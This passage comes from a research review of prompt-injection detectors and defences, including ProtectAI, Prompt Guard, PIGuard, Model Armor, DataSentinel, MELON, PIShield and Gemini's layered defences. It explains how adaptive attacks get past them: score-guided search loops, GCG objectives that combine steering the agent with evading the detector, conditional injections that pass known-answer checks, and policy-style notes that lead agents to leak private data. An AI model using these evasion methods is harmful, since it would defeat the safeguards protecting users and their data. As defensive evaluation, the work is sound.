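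*CourtGuard* (2025) tests a detector made of several cooperating language models on a broader sample. It draws 5,000 emails at random from both stages and adds harmless prompts from NotInject and Qualifire to measure false alarms too. But a random sample still consists largely of the emails contestants sent most often. A harder test would use only the emails that got past a detector and made the assistant act, with repeats removed. Even those emails are a static attack set for any new detector, because contestants wrote them to beat Microsoft's.

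## Four detectors against attackers who get feedback

Entries from a finished contest can't show how well a new detector will hold up, so somebody has to attack each detector afresh. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this for twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Four of them are injection detectors: ProtectAI's classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The fourteen authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, so Google researchers helped to break Model Armor. The paper came out in October 2025 and appeared at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, in 2026.

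The attack program received the detector's score and verdict after every attempt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, it got past three of the four detectors and made the agent act in at least 90 percent of scenarios.

### The same test on images, then on agents

Carlini had run a similar test eight years earlier. Small changes to a picture's pixels can make image-labeling software mislabel it, even if a person sees no difference. Researchers had built detectors to spot such altered pictures, and Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

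Two of the ten detectors resemble today's injection detectors, because their developers trained them on known attacks. On pictures of handwritten digits, both caught about 98 percent of the altered ones when the attacker didn't know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner then had their program look for pictures that fooled both the detector and the labelling software. It succeeded every time, and the changes had to be only about 10 percent larger. The other eight detectors also failed against attacks designed for them.

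An attacker may not need a copy of the detector. Carlini and Wagner also considered an attacker who knows only how the developer trained it. This attacker trains a substitute on similar pictures, finds attacks that fool the substitute, and tries them on the real detector. Hackett and colleagues later did much the same with text. They used an open detector to rank words, then used the ranking to attack a closed one.

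Automatic attacks are harder on text than on pictures, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter and calculate whether that helps, but it can't change a word by 1 percent. But attackers have more freedom with text, since an injection can use any wording that makes the model act, while an altered picture has to stay close to the original.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tried this on eight defences for agents. Three were detectors: ProtectAI's classifier, an LLM judge and a perplexity filter. Zhan and colleagues had full access to the agents and the defences. To beat the classifier and the judge, they used GCG to add a string of tokens that lowered a combined score:

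$$L=\alpha L_{\text{attack}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{detect}}$$

Here $L_{\text{attack}}$ falls as the agent becomes more likely to use the attacker's tool, $L_{\text{detect}}$ falls as the detector becomes more likely to pass the text, and *α* sets their relative weight. ProtectAI's classifier splits text into tokens differently than the agents do, so the program worked on the two goals in turn when attacking it.

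On 100 cases from InjecAgent, ProtectAI's classifier flagged 61 percent of the original attacks. After the program adapted them, the classifier flagged 1 percent of those aimed at one agent and 10 percent of those aimed at the other. The perplexity filter caught 65 percent of ordinary GCG strings, but only 1 percent after Zhan and colleagues switched to a program that produces more readable text. Attacks succeeded more than 50 percent of the time against each of the eight defences. One of the agents had followed only 9 percent of the original attacks with no defence at all, so the added strings also made the agent much easier to control.

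The study ran its agents on small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, tested each defence separately, and did not measure false alarms. Few attackers have full access to the agent they target.

### Propose, score, keep, repeat

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, tries them on the detector and the model, keeps the ones that do best, and uses the results to propose new ones.

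Suppose an attacker wants a calendar assistant to send an email. He first tries a blunt order, which the detector scores at 0.98. His second attempt presents the email as part of arranging a meeting and scores 0.60, so he keeps it and writes variants. One variant scores 0.20 and gets through, but the assistant ignores it. He then works on persuading the assistant while keeping the score low. Without the scores, he couldn't tell that the second attempt was an improvement, because the detector blocked both.

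There are four main ways to run the loop:

- Gradient methods calculate which tokens to change, as GCG does. They usually need the model's weights, and Nasr and colleagues still find them unreliable on text.
- Reinforcement learning has a language model write the attacks, then adjusts that model's weights so that it writes more of the kind that score well.
- Search leaves the weights alone. It keeps a pool of candidates and has a language model rewrite the promising ones.
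- People can do all of this by hand.

Nasr and colleagues attacked the detectors with both an automated search and human attackers. In the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro read earlier attempts and their results, then wrote eight new attempts at a time. A second language model rated each attempt from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would show no progress until an attempt succeeded. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, but it mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200.

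The test used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo's office, travel and Slack tasks. Each scenario pairs a user's goal with an attacker's goal, and the attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted.

### PIGuard held up best, at a high price

The table shows results for two of the four models that Nasr and colleagues protected. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which gives the number of queries a typical successful attack needed.

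| Detector | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 75 | 74.2 | 13 |
| ProtectAI | 90 | 81 | 39.2 | 30 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 94 | 75 | 72.2 | 21 |
| Model Armor | 90 | 56 | 58.8 | 22 |
| PIGuard | 71 | 49 | 39.2 | 46 |

The paper's text puts all three weaker detectors above 90 percent, but its detailed results show exactly 90 percent for ProtectAI and Model Armor.

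Every attack on the unprotected Gemini succeeded, so the first column shows fairly directly how much each detector helped. Three of them stopped between 6 and 10 percent of attacks, and PIGuard stopped 29 percent. With GPT-5 Mini, Prompt Guard 2 made no difference. Attacks on that model succeeded more often with ProtectAI's classifier than with no detector, probably by chance or because the results leave out scenarios in which the classifier had removed the secret the attacker was after. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini.

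Three of the detectors didn't offer much protection even against an attack that hadn't been adapted to get past them. AgentDojo's standard attack worked on Gemini in 15 to 28 percent of scenarios with these detectors and 30 percent without them.

PIGuard was the most resistant detector with all four models, but Gemini completed only 39.2 percent of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74.2 percent without it. This fits Liu's finding that PIGuard would block more than half of AgentDojo's tasks when nobody is attacking. A detector that flags text this often will stop some adapted attacks for that reason alone.

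Nasr and colleagues doubt that this resistance would hold up if the developer tuned the detector to an acceptable false-positive rate. Liu's results suggest that it wouldn't, since PIGuard missed nearly all of AgentDojo's known attacks at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

### Attacks that look like office notes

Many of the successful texts look like ordinary notes. One that got past ProtectAI's classifier claimed that a new company policy required an extra administrative step whenever somebody moved a meeting. The attacker wanted the agent to take that step. The note contained no threat and didn't tell the agent to disregard anything. Nasr and colleagues argue that detectors can't flag such texts, particularly without their context, unless they also flag many more harmless ones. Offices have policies about rescheduling meetings, and people put them in calendar entries. Aim Labs' email to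 Copilot worked in a similar way, but people wrote that email, whereas a program arrived at this note by following the scores.

A less discreet text that got past Model Armor set out a procedure for AI assistants and named the tool to use. A better classifier could presumably catch it, since few genuine calendar entries contain such instructions. The classifier's developer could add the text to the training data, but the attacker could then run the loop again on the new version.

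The search used encodings, other languages, unusual formats and fake system logs, all of which researchers already knew about. Nasr and colleagues saw no new kind of attack among the results. The search seems to have succeeded because it tested many known ideas and had a good measure of which ones were working.

Nasr and colleagues also write that combining detectors doesn't solve the problem, and that their attacks still worked against several at once. They give no figures for this, and their main experiments test one defence at a time, so Microsoft's contest is still the better evidence on combinations.

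### A contest with more than 500 people

The human attackers took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people worked on 40 challenges, again based on AgentDojo. They saw the user's task and the attacker's goal, and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The organisers didn't tell them which model they were attacking or that a defence might be present. Shorter attacks earned more points, so people had a reason to keep working after their first success.

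People beat every challenge. The detailed results cover two of the four detectors, ProtectAI's classifier and Prompt Guard 2. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8 percent of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard 2 in place, compared with 9.3 percent with no defence. A detector that only blocks text can't help an attacker, so the difference must come from who was submitting and what they had already tried. Perhaps people who had solved one version reused their text on the other. The share of successful submissions in an open contest is therefore a poor measure of a detector.

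Nasr and colleagues also compared people with the search program on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The program succeeded in 69 percent, and people collectively in 100 percent. The scenarios cover all the defences tested on AgentDojo, so these figures aren't specific to detectors. The comparison favours people because it counts one run of the program but the combined attempts of everyone who tried a scenario, which could be several hundred people. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, and the program did better than the other two.

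### Retests in 2026

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained a small language model by reinforcement learning to write injections, using only the protected system's outputs as feedback, without any detector's score. They tested it against several defences, including PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard, on 13 sets of tasks such as answering questions about a document. The defences that let the protected model do its ordinary work well were easy to break, and the more resistant ones blocked a lot of harmless text. Nasr's results for PIGuard show the same trade-off with a different attacker and different tasks.

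*WARD* (2026) gives a similar figure for Prompt Guard, with adaptive attacks succeeding 92.14 percent of the time on average across 13 datasets. The paper presents a competing detector and reports that it kept attack success low under the same attacks. The developers of all four detectors in Nasr's study also reported good results, so an independent team would need to attack this one before anyone could rely on the claim.

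*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) comes closest to retesting a current commercial system. The researchers used Nasr's 80 scenarios to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences switched on. Their program, in which several AI agents share notes while looking for an attack, succeeded in 6 of the 80 scenarios within 25 queries. An older public program succeeded in 2. The unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro had been much easier to attack, since half of the successful attacks on it took 13 queries or fewer.

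It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the external defences. Kurakin and colleagues ran the same attacking model against the same version of Gemini with those defences off, in 100 scenarios of their own, and it succeeded about 89 percent of the time. But in that test the attacker had 150 queries instead of 25, and its goals were harmless actions, such as logging a blood-pressure reading, which a model has less reason to refuse.

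### What 250 attempts can do

Even a very good detector has trouble with an attacker who can keep trying. If it misses each attack with probability *m*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of *n* is

$$P=1-(1-m)^n$$

If a detector misses 1 percent of attacks, the chance that it misses at least one of 250 attempts is $1-0.99^{250}$, or about 92 percent. The chance passes one half after 69 attempts. But a missed text must also work on the model. If one missed text in ten does, each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 250 succeeds is 22 percent.

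Real attempts are not independent. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so sending it again achieves nothing, and a slightly reworded copy will usually score about the same. Some targets are also harder than others. Suppose the detector misses everything sent to one target in a hundred and nothing sent to the rest. Its average miss rate is 1 percent, but after 250 attempts on a random target the attacker's chance is still 1 percent. More generally, when *m* varies between targets, repeated attempts help less than the average miss rate suggests:

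$$1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-m)^n\right]\le 1-\left(1-\mathbb{E}[m]\right)^n$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all targets. The gap was large in Yin's experiments. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, a single attempt by the trained attacker succeeded 24 percent of the time. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 94 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 38 percent. The attacks targeted a model with no separate detector, but the same reasoning applies when there is one.

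Feedback has the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt. More training also brought some of the difficult targets in Yin's test within reach. After Yin and colleagues trained the attacker on more varied tasks, its success rate in ten attempts rose from 38 to 75 percent. The 92 percent is therefore a rough guide at best, too high for an attacker who sends 250 versions of one idea and possibly too low for one who adapts well.

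A persistent attacker also needs a weakness to find. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. But when ordinary program code checked each answer before it reached the user, 15,000 attacks produced no leaks.

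### Would a real attacker have this much help?

These tests may be unrealistic, since a criminal rarely gets a detector's score after every attempt, or 800 queries against the system he wants to attack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume a generous computing budget because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computing it takes to break. They argue that a defence that falls to a day's work on rented hardware isn't secure in the way that good encryption is. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues took the opposite view in 2023, arguing that a filter is useful if it makes attacks require much more computing.

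Even by that standard, the detectors in Nasr's test don't do well. On Gemini, they raised the median number of queries a successful attack needed from 13 to between 21 and 46, and even 46 is little extra work for an attacker. These medians leave out scenarios where the attack never succeeded, so they understate PIGuard's effect in particular.

The lack of feedback is a more serious problem for the attacker. The search program had the user's exact request and the agent's response to each attempt, and it tailored a text to each scenario. Someone emailing a stranger doesn't know what that person will ask the assistant next week. First attempts can also be very weak. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, an automated attacker's first attempt succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time across 21 scenarios.

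But the attacker can get feedback elsewhere. He can download every detector in Nasr's test except Model Armor for free, and he can rehearse against the agent on his own account, as the winner of Microsoft's contest pointed out. Such practice can carry over to new tasks. Yin's attacker trained on 100 examples from one set of question-answering tasks, against a model whose developers had trained it to resist injections. Its attacks on that model then worked 87 percent of the time on a single attempt across 13 sets of tasks, 12 of them new to it. Because it trained against the same model it later attacked, the result applies best to an attacker who can get the same product as the victim.

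Contestants in Nasr's human test beat every challenge, even though they had less feedback than the program because they couldn't see the detector's score. They could see the agent's reasoning, which many products hide, but the leading teams in Microsoft's contest succeeded without seeing it.

A rate limit can't stop attackers from practicing on their own computers. On a real account, the limit would have to be very strict, because even at one attempt a minute, 46 attempts take less than an hour. Limits and alarms work better when the attacker has to send every attempt to the victim. The objection therefore has some merit for a company with a private detector and an unusual agent, but little for one that puts a downloadable detector in front of a well-known assistant.

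Attacks succeed more often when the attacker has a stronger model or more queries, and an attacker can buy both. In Kurakin's tests without external defences, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack that three weaker Gemini models produced within 150 queries. When another copy of Gemini 4 Argon produced the attacks, it resisted 87 percent of them, and only 66 percent when the limit rose to 320 queries.

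Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are fairly easy to install and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, so they are useful as a limited part of a wider defence. Someone who copies an old injection from a website and pastes it into a thousand emails, for example, isn't using feedback to improve it. But attacks that do use feedback are becoming easier to run. Yin and colleagues have published the code for their attacker, and *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a program that starts with injections found on real websites and revises them whenever they fail against the target agent. The revised versions succeeded against agents 78.79 percent of the time on average.

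## DataSentinel and MELON: checks on how the model reacts

The detectors in the previous section score a text's wording, so an attacker can keep rewriting the text until the score falls. Other detectors give the suspect text to a language model and check how the model responds. Synonyms and odd spellings should not defeat these detectors, because an injection that still works on the model should still produce a detectable response. Nasr and colleagues tested two such defences, DataSentinel and MELON, whose developers had each reported that very few attacks got through.

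### A secret for the model to repeat

DataSentinel builds on known-answer detection, an idea from 2022. The detector picks a random secret, such as seven letters. It tells a separate language model, the detection model, to repeat the secret once and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the suspect text. With an ordinary film review, the model has only one instruction to follow, so it returns the secret. If the review contains an injection that asks whether another passage is positive or negative, the model may answer "negative" instead. The secret is missing, so the detector flags the review. In symbols:

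$$D(x)=\begin{cases}\text{injected} & \text{if } k\notin g(s_k\Vert x)\\ \text{harmless} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the suspect text, *k* is the secret, $s_k$ is the instruction to repeat *k*, and *g* is the detection model. ‖ means that two texts are joined.

An ordinary model does this job unreliably because it sometimes ignores the injection and returns the secret. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that known-answer detection missed up to 21 percent of one type of machine-generated attack and flagged up to 10 percent of harmless texts. They trained the detection model to be more vulnerable to injections, so that it would more often obey them and fail to return the secret. They could do this because the detection model has no tools for an attacker to misuse.

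The training is a minimax game, in which one side minimises a quantity that the other side tries to maximise:

$$\min_g\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum\max_{x_c}\Big(-\ell(k,g(s_k\Vert x_c))-\alpha\,\ell(y_e,f(s_t\Vert x_c))\Big)+\frac{\beta}{M}\sum\ell(k,g(s_k\Vert x_t))\right]$$

The loss ℓ is small when a model's output is close to the target. The protected model is *f*, the user's instruction $s_t$, the harmless text $x_t$, the injected text $x_c$, and the output the attacker wants $y_e$. The first sum runs over *N* pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, and the second over *M* harmless texts. The inner part simulates an attacker looking for a text that makes the detection model return the secret and the protected model do the attacker's task. The outer part trains the detection model to return the secret on harmless texts but not on the texts the attacker finds. The weights *α* and *β*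 both default to 1.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly, so Liu and colleagues alternate between improving the attack and training the detection model. In each of three rounds, GCG, a program that improves an attack by swapping tokens, runs for ten steps, and then the detection model trains for 500. The whole process takes about three hours on one graphics card.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation. It flagged almost no harmless texts and missed at most 7 percent of any existing type of attack. It also missed at most 6 percent of the attacks they adapted to it, except when the user's task and the attacker's were both sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). In that case it missed 87 percent of the attacks optimised with GCG. An attacker who wants a bad review to count as a good one can add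 words that sway the judgement without giving an instruction, and the model can still repeat the secret as requested.

### Obeying the injection and still returning the secret

Known-answer detection assumes that a model can't both follow an injection and return the secret. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that it can. The attacker doesn't know the secret, but it is in the same prompt as the injected text, so the detection model can read it. The attacker can therefore write an injection that gives one instruction if the prompt contains a known-answer test and another if it doesn't. The detection model follows the injection and returns the secret, so the text passes. The protected model's prompt contains no test, so that model carries out the attacker's task.

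Such an attack gets past the detector in two ways:

$$P(\text{miss})=\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$$

The detection model follows the detector's instruction with probability $\varepsilon_1$ and the injection with probability $\varepsilon_2$. The detector misses an ordinary injection with probability $\varepsilon_1$, but it misses a conditional one with probability $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$, because following either instruction results in a miss. If the model always follows one instruction or the other, this sum is 1 and the detector misses every conditional injection. DataSentinel's training lowers $\varepsilon_1$ by raising $\varepsilon_2$, so it doesn't help against conditional injections.

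The detection model usually handles the condition correctly. Choudhary and colleagues tried 500 different secrets, and DataSentinel's model output the secret 94 percent of the time on average. They then ran the full attack with seven attacker tasks. DataSentinel caught less than 13 percent of the attacks for six of the tasks, with a low of 1.33 percent. It caught 53.5 percent for summarisation, the task its developers had trained it on. With the detector in place, the attacks achieved the attacker's goal up to about 88 percent of the time, depending on the task and the protected model.

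Choudhary and colleagues wrote the attack by hand, without access to any model's weights. They knew the wording of the detector's instruction but not the secret. Their texts contained only the attack, which makes it stronger but easier for a person to notice. They also compared DataSentinel's detection model with the same model before the special training. The training improved its results on existing attacks by only about 1 percent and made it up to 88 percent worse on the conditional attack.

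Liu and colleagues had already tried a conditional attack of their own, and DataSentinel caught every example. The two attacks use much the same idea in different words, but DataSentinel's perfect score against the first did not predict how it would do against the second. Its developers could add conditional attacks to the training data, but Choudhary and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because an attacker can word the condition in endless ways. The training would also have conflicting aims, because the model must obey injections in general but disobey those that ask for the secret.

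Nasr and colleagues broke DataSentinel with a different kind of text, generated with reinforcement learning. They used two of DataSentinel's own tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection. The user asked for one, and the attack had to make the model do the other. The attacks got past the detector in every case, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy whichever task it was, about as well as with no defence.

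DataSentinel's original tests included one of these pairings, with spam detection as the user's task and sentiment analysis as the attacker's. Liu and colleagues found that DataSentinel missed 1 percent of optimised attacks in that case. However, they ran GCG for only 50 steps, and Nasr and colleagues give 500 as the usual number. The low miss rate was probably due more to this short run than to the detector.

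The attack that Nasr and colleagues print for the other direction redefines the task so that a text's sentiment becomes one clue to whether the text is spam. It contains no condition about a secret. They point out that such a change of definition would be very hard to detect.

### Running the agent a second time

MELON protects agents, and it looks at tool calls instead of a secret. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that once an injection has taken over an agent, the agent's next action hardly depends on what the user asked for:

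$$P(a\mid u,o)\approx P(a\mid o)$$

Here *a* is the agent's next action, *u* is the user's request together with the agent's earlier actions, and *o* is the outputs of its tools. Normally, the action is much more likely given the request than without it.

Suppose a user asks when the next meeting is, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to email the guest list to an outsider. MELON does the following at each step:

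1. The agent reads the calendar and proposes its next tool call, which MELON holds back for the moment.
2. MELON runs the same model again on the tool outputs alone. In place of the user's request, it gives a neutral one, such as to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. It records any tool calls from this masked run and keeps them for later steps, because the real agent may finish the user's task before turning to the attacker's.
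4. It turns each call into a short description and compares the descriptions numerically. If a proposed call is similar enough to a recorded one, MELON stops the agent.

Here the call that emails the guest list appears in both runs, so MELON blocks it. Without an injection, summarising a calendar requires no tools, so there are no calls to match. The real agent often ignores an injection, and MELON then lets it finish the user's task even if the masked run calls a tool.

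Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with four fixed attack styles. On average, it cut the attack success rate from 16.06 to 0.24 percent with GPT-4o and from 28.50 to 1.27 percent with Llama-3.3-70B. It also roughly doubled the cost of running the model and reduced the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed from 80 to 68 percent.

MELON raised a false alarm on nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues count these cases as real security risks. That is reasonable when anyone can edit the list, but the alarm is wrong for a user who wrote the list.

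They also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. Nearly three quarters succeeded through the agent's answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON compares only tool calls, so it can't catch these. In another 15 percent, the real agent used information already in the tool outputs while the masked run fetched it again, so the calls didn't match.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee for a version with many neutral requests. It averages the similarity between the real action and *n* masked runs and flags the action if the average exceeds a threshold *θ*. If malicious actions have an expected similarity $\mu_V$ above the threshold, the chance of a miss is at most

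$$\exp\left(-2n(\mu_V-\theta)^2\right)$$

With 100 masked runs, an expected similarity of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, this comes to about 0.03 percent (the paper prints 0.018). The assumption about $\mu_V$ is the weak point, because the attacker writes the text and can try to bring the attack's similarity below the threshold. If he succeeds, averaging over more runs makes a miss more likely.

Nasr and colleagues' search program got past the ordinary version of MELON without explicit information about the defence. It happened to find texts that triggered the malicious call only in the real run, and its attacks on Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 76 percent of the time. When it had the MELON paper and code, it soon found conditional instructions to behave differently during a summarising task, and its success rate rose to 95 percent. People in the accompanying contest beat MELON 69 times.

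The 76 percent is more worrying, because it suggests that keeping the neutral request secret wouldn't help much. Nasr and colleagues don't explain how those texts worked, but many of their attacks on other defences, like the note about rescheduled meetings, present the malicious action as a required step in the user's task. Such a step is relevant when an agent is moving a meeting, but not when a model is summarising a calendar. The action then depends on the user's request, which violates MELON's starting assumption.

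### A test that differs from normal use

DataSentinel and MELON both test a text in one situation to predict its effect in another. DataSentinel's detection model receives the text after a request to repeat a secret, and MELON's masked run receives it after a request for a summary, but the protected model receives it after the user's request. An attacker therefore needs a text that passes the test but still manipulates the protected model. The attacker can write an instruction that explicitly applies only in normal use, or one that only makes sense as part of the user's task.

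Liu and colleagues measured this gap themselves, using the same model for the detector and the application. They tested two models whose developers had trained them to resist injections. The detector missed 99 percent of the adapted attacks with one model and 95 percent with the other. Most of the missed attacks then failed, but 5 and 4 percent of them, respectively, made the model carry out the attacker's task, even though it had ignored the injection during the check. Performance on the users' own tasks also fell, from 0.65 to 0.45 on one model and from 0.70 to 0.50 on the other.

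A developer can't make either test identical to normal use. DataSentinel needs a question with a known answer, and nobody knows the right answer to a user's request in advance. If MELON's second run used the user's request, it would repeat the legitimate tool calls, and they would all look like attacks. Varying the neutral request at random would make the test harder to recognise, but it wouldn't stop an injected text whose effect depends on the user's task, because the neutral request always differs from that task.

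### Reading activations and attention

A detector can also check the model's activations while the model reads, before it writes anything. TaskTracker, from Microsoft's email contest, compares two readings of the activations. PIShield is simpler and needs only one.

As a language model processes a text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates these lists. Researchers call this the residual stream. PIShield takes the list for the last token at one chosen layer, because it draws on everything before it. A linear classifier then weights the numbers, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability:

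$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers, and *w* and *b* are weights the classifier learns from examples. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained the classifier on 10,000 harmless texts and 10,000 with an inserted instruction, and kept the layer that best separated the two. The signal seems to come from the training that teaches models to follow instructions, because no layer worked well in a version of the model without that training.

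PIShield flagged 0.5 percent of harmless texts on average and missed 1.4 percent of attacks. DataSentinel, which shares several authors with PIShield, did much worse in the same tests. It flagged every harmless text in two sets of long documents, perhaps because the detection model fails to recall the secret when the text is long. PIShield is also over twenty times as fast, because its model reads the text only once and doesn't write an answer.

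The developers then attacked PIShield with full access to both the model and the classifier. They used GCG to rewrite injections so that they would both lower the detector's score and make the protected model give the attacker's answer. After 100 rounds on 100 examples from each of four sets, PIShield missed 2 percent of the attacks in one set and none in the others.

Zou and colleagues suggest that steering the model and evading PIShield may be "inherently contradictory" goals. A text has to register as an instruction in order to steer the model, and PIShield is designed to detect that. The more strongly the text steers the model, the easier it should be to detect. If they are right, PIShield has an advantage over a text classifier, which an attacker can fool by removing words typical of injections without weakening the instruction.

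The experiment only weakly supports this idea, because a low miss rate doesn't show whether GCG found any text that still steered the model. If it found none, the result may reflect a poor search rather than a conflict between the goals. DataSentinel also did well against GCG in its developers' tests, then failed against attacks written in ordinary sentences.

PIShield also checks text under different conditions from those in which the agent uses it. It reads the suspect text without the user's request, and often in a smaller model than the one it protects. A note about company policy can look like plain information to the detector but work as an instruction when an agent is moving a meeting. Evading the detector conflicts with steering the agent only if the text has to look like an instruction in both settings. Some attacks don't need an instruction at all, as DataSentinel's trouble with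 sentiment analysis showed.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may raise false alarms on data that legitimately contains instructions. An honest auditor's request for signed contracts is one such instruction, and the classifier's harmless training examples came from collections without any injected instructions.

Other detectors use attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. Attention Tracker checks whether attention shifts from the user's instruction to an injected one. *BASIS* (August 2026) trains a classifier on attention patterns recorded while the model processes the prompt. On Qwen3-8B, the classifier had an AUROC of 1.000 on all four tasks. AUROC is the probability that a random injected text scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUROC was also 1.000 when the classifier was trained on one type of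 attack and tested on another.

Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models in the same study, and *BASIS* describes detecting an injected instruction in this setting as essentially trivial, so the test may have been easy. In Zou's experiments, Attention Tracker missed 55 percent of attacks on average and flagged 98 and 99 percent of the harmless texts in the two sets of long documents. Part of the difference comes from the measure, since AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but Zou and colleagues found no threshold at which Attention Tracker did well on all four of their short-text sets. The test across attack types also uses known formats, and it doesn't show what happens when someone optimises a text against the classifier.

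*BASIS* also criticises known-answer detection for measuring how susceptible a model is rather than whether an injection is present. A developer may want either measurement, depending on the purpose. An injection that the model ignores does no harm, and MELON deliberately lets the agent continue when this happens. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes several "related but non-equivalent" properties, including whether an injection is present, whether it diverts the model's attention and whether the model recognises it as an injection. A detector can measure one accurately and still fail to predict whether the attack will work.

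All the figures for PIShield and BASIS come from their developers. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked didn't include a detector that reads activations or attention, and BASIS came out ten months later. The closest outside test is Microsoft's contest, where the leading teams all beat TaskTracker. In a June 2026 study, adaptive attacks also drove the detection rates of jailbreak detectors to near zero. Those figures don't carry over directly to prompt injection, but in both cases the attacker tries to lower the detector's score while keeping the text's effect on the model.

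### Which parts an attacker can optimise against

PIShield and BASIS both depend on a learned signal, the score of a trained classifier, which changes with the text. Anyone with a copy of the model and the classifier can calculate which edits lower the score. Reading activations makes the search harder for an attacker who sees only verdicts, but they can still send variants and keep the ones that pass.

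DataSentinel and MELON each end in a fixed rule, but they apply it to the output of a model that has read the attacker's text. DataSentinel checks whether a trained model's answer contains seven particular letters. No wording can confuse that check, but Choudhary's attack works on the model that produces the answer. MELON, which needs no training of its own, compares the tool calls from two runs of a language model. Both runs include the attacker's text, so an attacker who can influence what the model does in each run can also influence whether the calls match.

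## Gemini: detectors as one layer of a developer's defence

A company that develops both a model and the product around it can change the prompt, retrain the model and restrict the model's tools, as well as add a detector. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported on several such defences in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The figures are for Gemini 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, so they are a poor guide to current models, but they are useful for comparing defences because the team tested each one first with ready-made attacks and then with attacks adapted to it.

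### Stealing a passport number

The team simulated an assistant that can read and send email or read and edit calendar events. Each conversation already contains something private, such as the user's passport number, when the user asks for a summary of the latest email or of a meeting invitation. That email or invitation comes from an attacker and contains text meant to make Gemini leak the private data. The attack succeeds if Gemini emails the data to the attacker or, in the calendar version, writes it into the description of an event that the attacker shares with the user.

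An attack succeeds only if Gemini makes the function call the attacker wants and includes the correct data. The attacker doesn't know the user's passport number or the rest of the conversation, so a single text has to work on many users. The team tuned its attack programs on one set of invented conversations and measured their success on 500 others.

Three programs generated the attacks. Actor-Critic uses one model to propose texts and another to suggest improvements, guided by how likely Gemini is to make the attacker's function call. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make the call more likely, so its attacks end in a jumble of tokens, like GCG's. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) uses only Gemini's output. It rewrites the most promising texts in ordinary language and drops the rest.

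In every version of the task, at least one program found a text that worked on more than 70 percent of the test conversations with an undefended Gemini 2.0. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce. The public version of Gemini 2.0 had further guardrails, which this test left out.

### Eight defences, before and after the attacks adapted

The team then tried eight defences on Gemini 2.0, one at a time, using the calendar version with a passport number. Four of them change what the model reads:

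- a description of prompt injection with examples, placed before the retrieved text
- spotlighting, which here inserts a special token at regular intervals in the retrieved text
- paraphrasing, in which another model rewords the retrieved text
- a warning after the retrieved text not to reveal the user's private information

The other four are checks. One is a perplexity filter. Another is self-reflection, in which Gemini itself judges whether an injection has taken place. The last two are classifiers that run as separate language models. The retrieved data classifier reads the untrusted text and Gemini's response, while the user instruction classifier reads only the user's request and Gemini's response.

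The table gives the highest attack success rate, in percent, that any of the three programs reached. For the four checks, an attack counted as a success only if it got past the check and also worked on Gemini.

| Defence | Attacks written for the undefended model | Attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Description and examples | 67.6 | 98.4 |
| Spotlighting | 75.2 | 82.4 |
| Paraphrasing | 77.4 | 95.2 |
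| Warning | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8 | 75.0 |
| Self-reflection | 44.2 | 66.2 |
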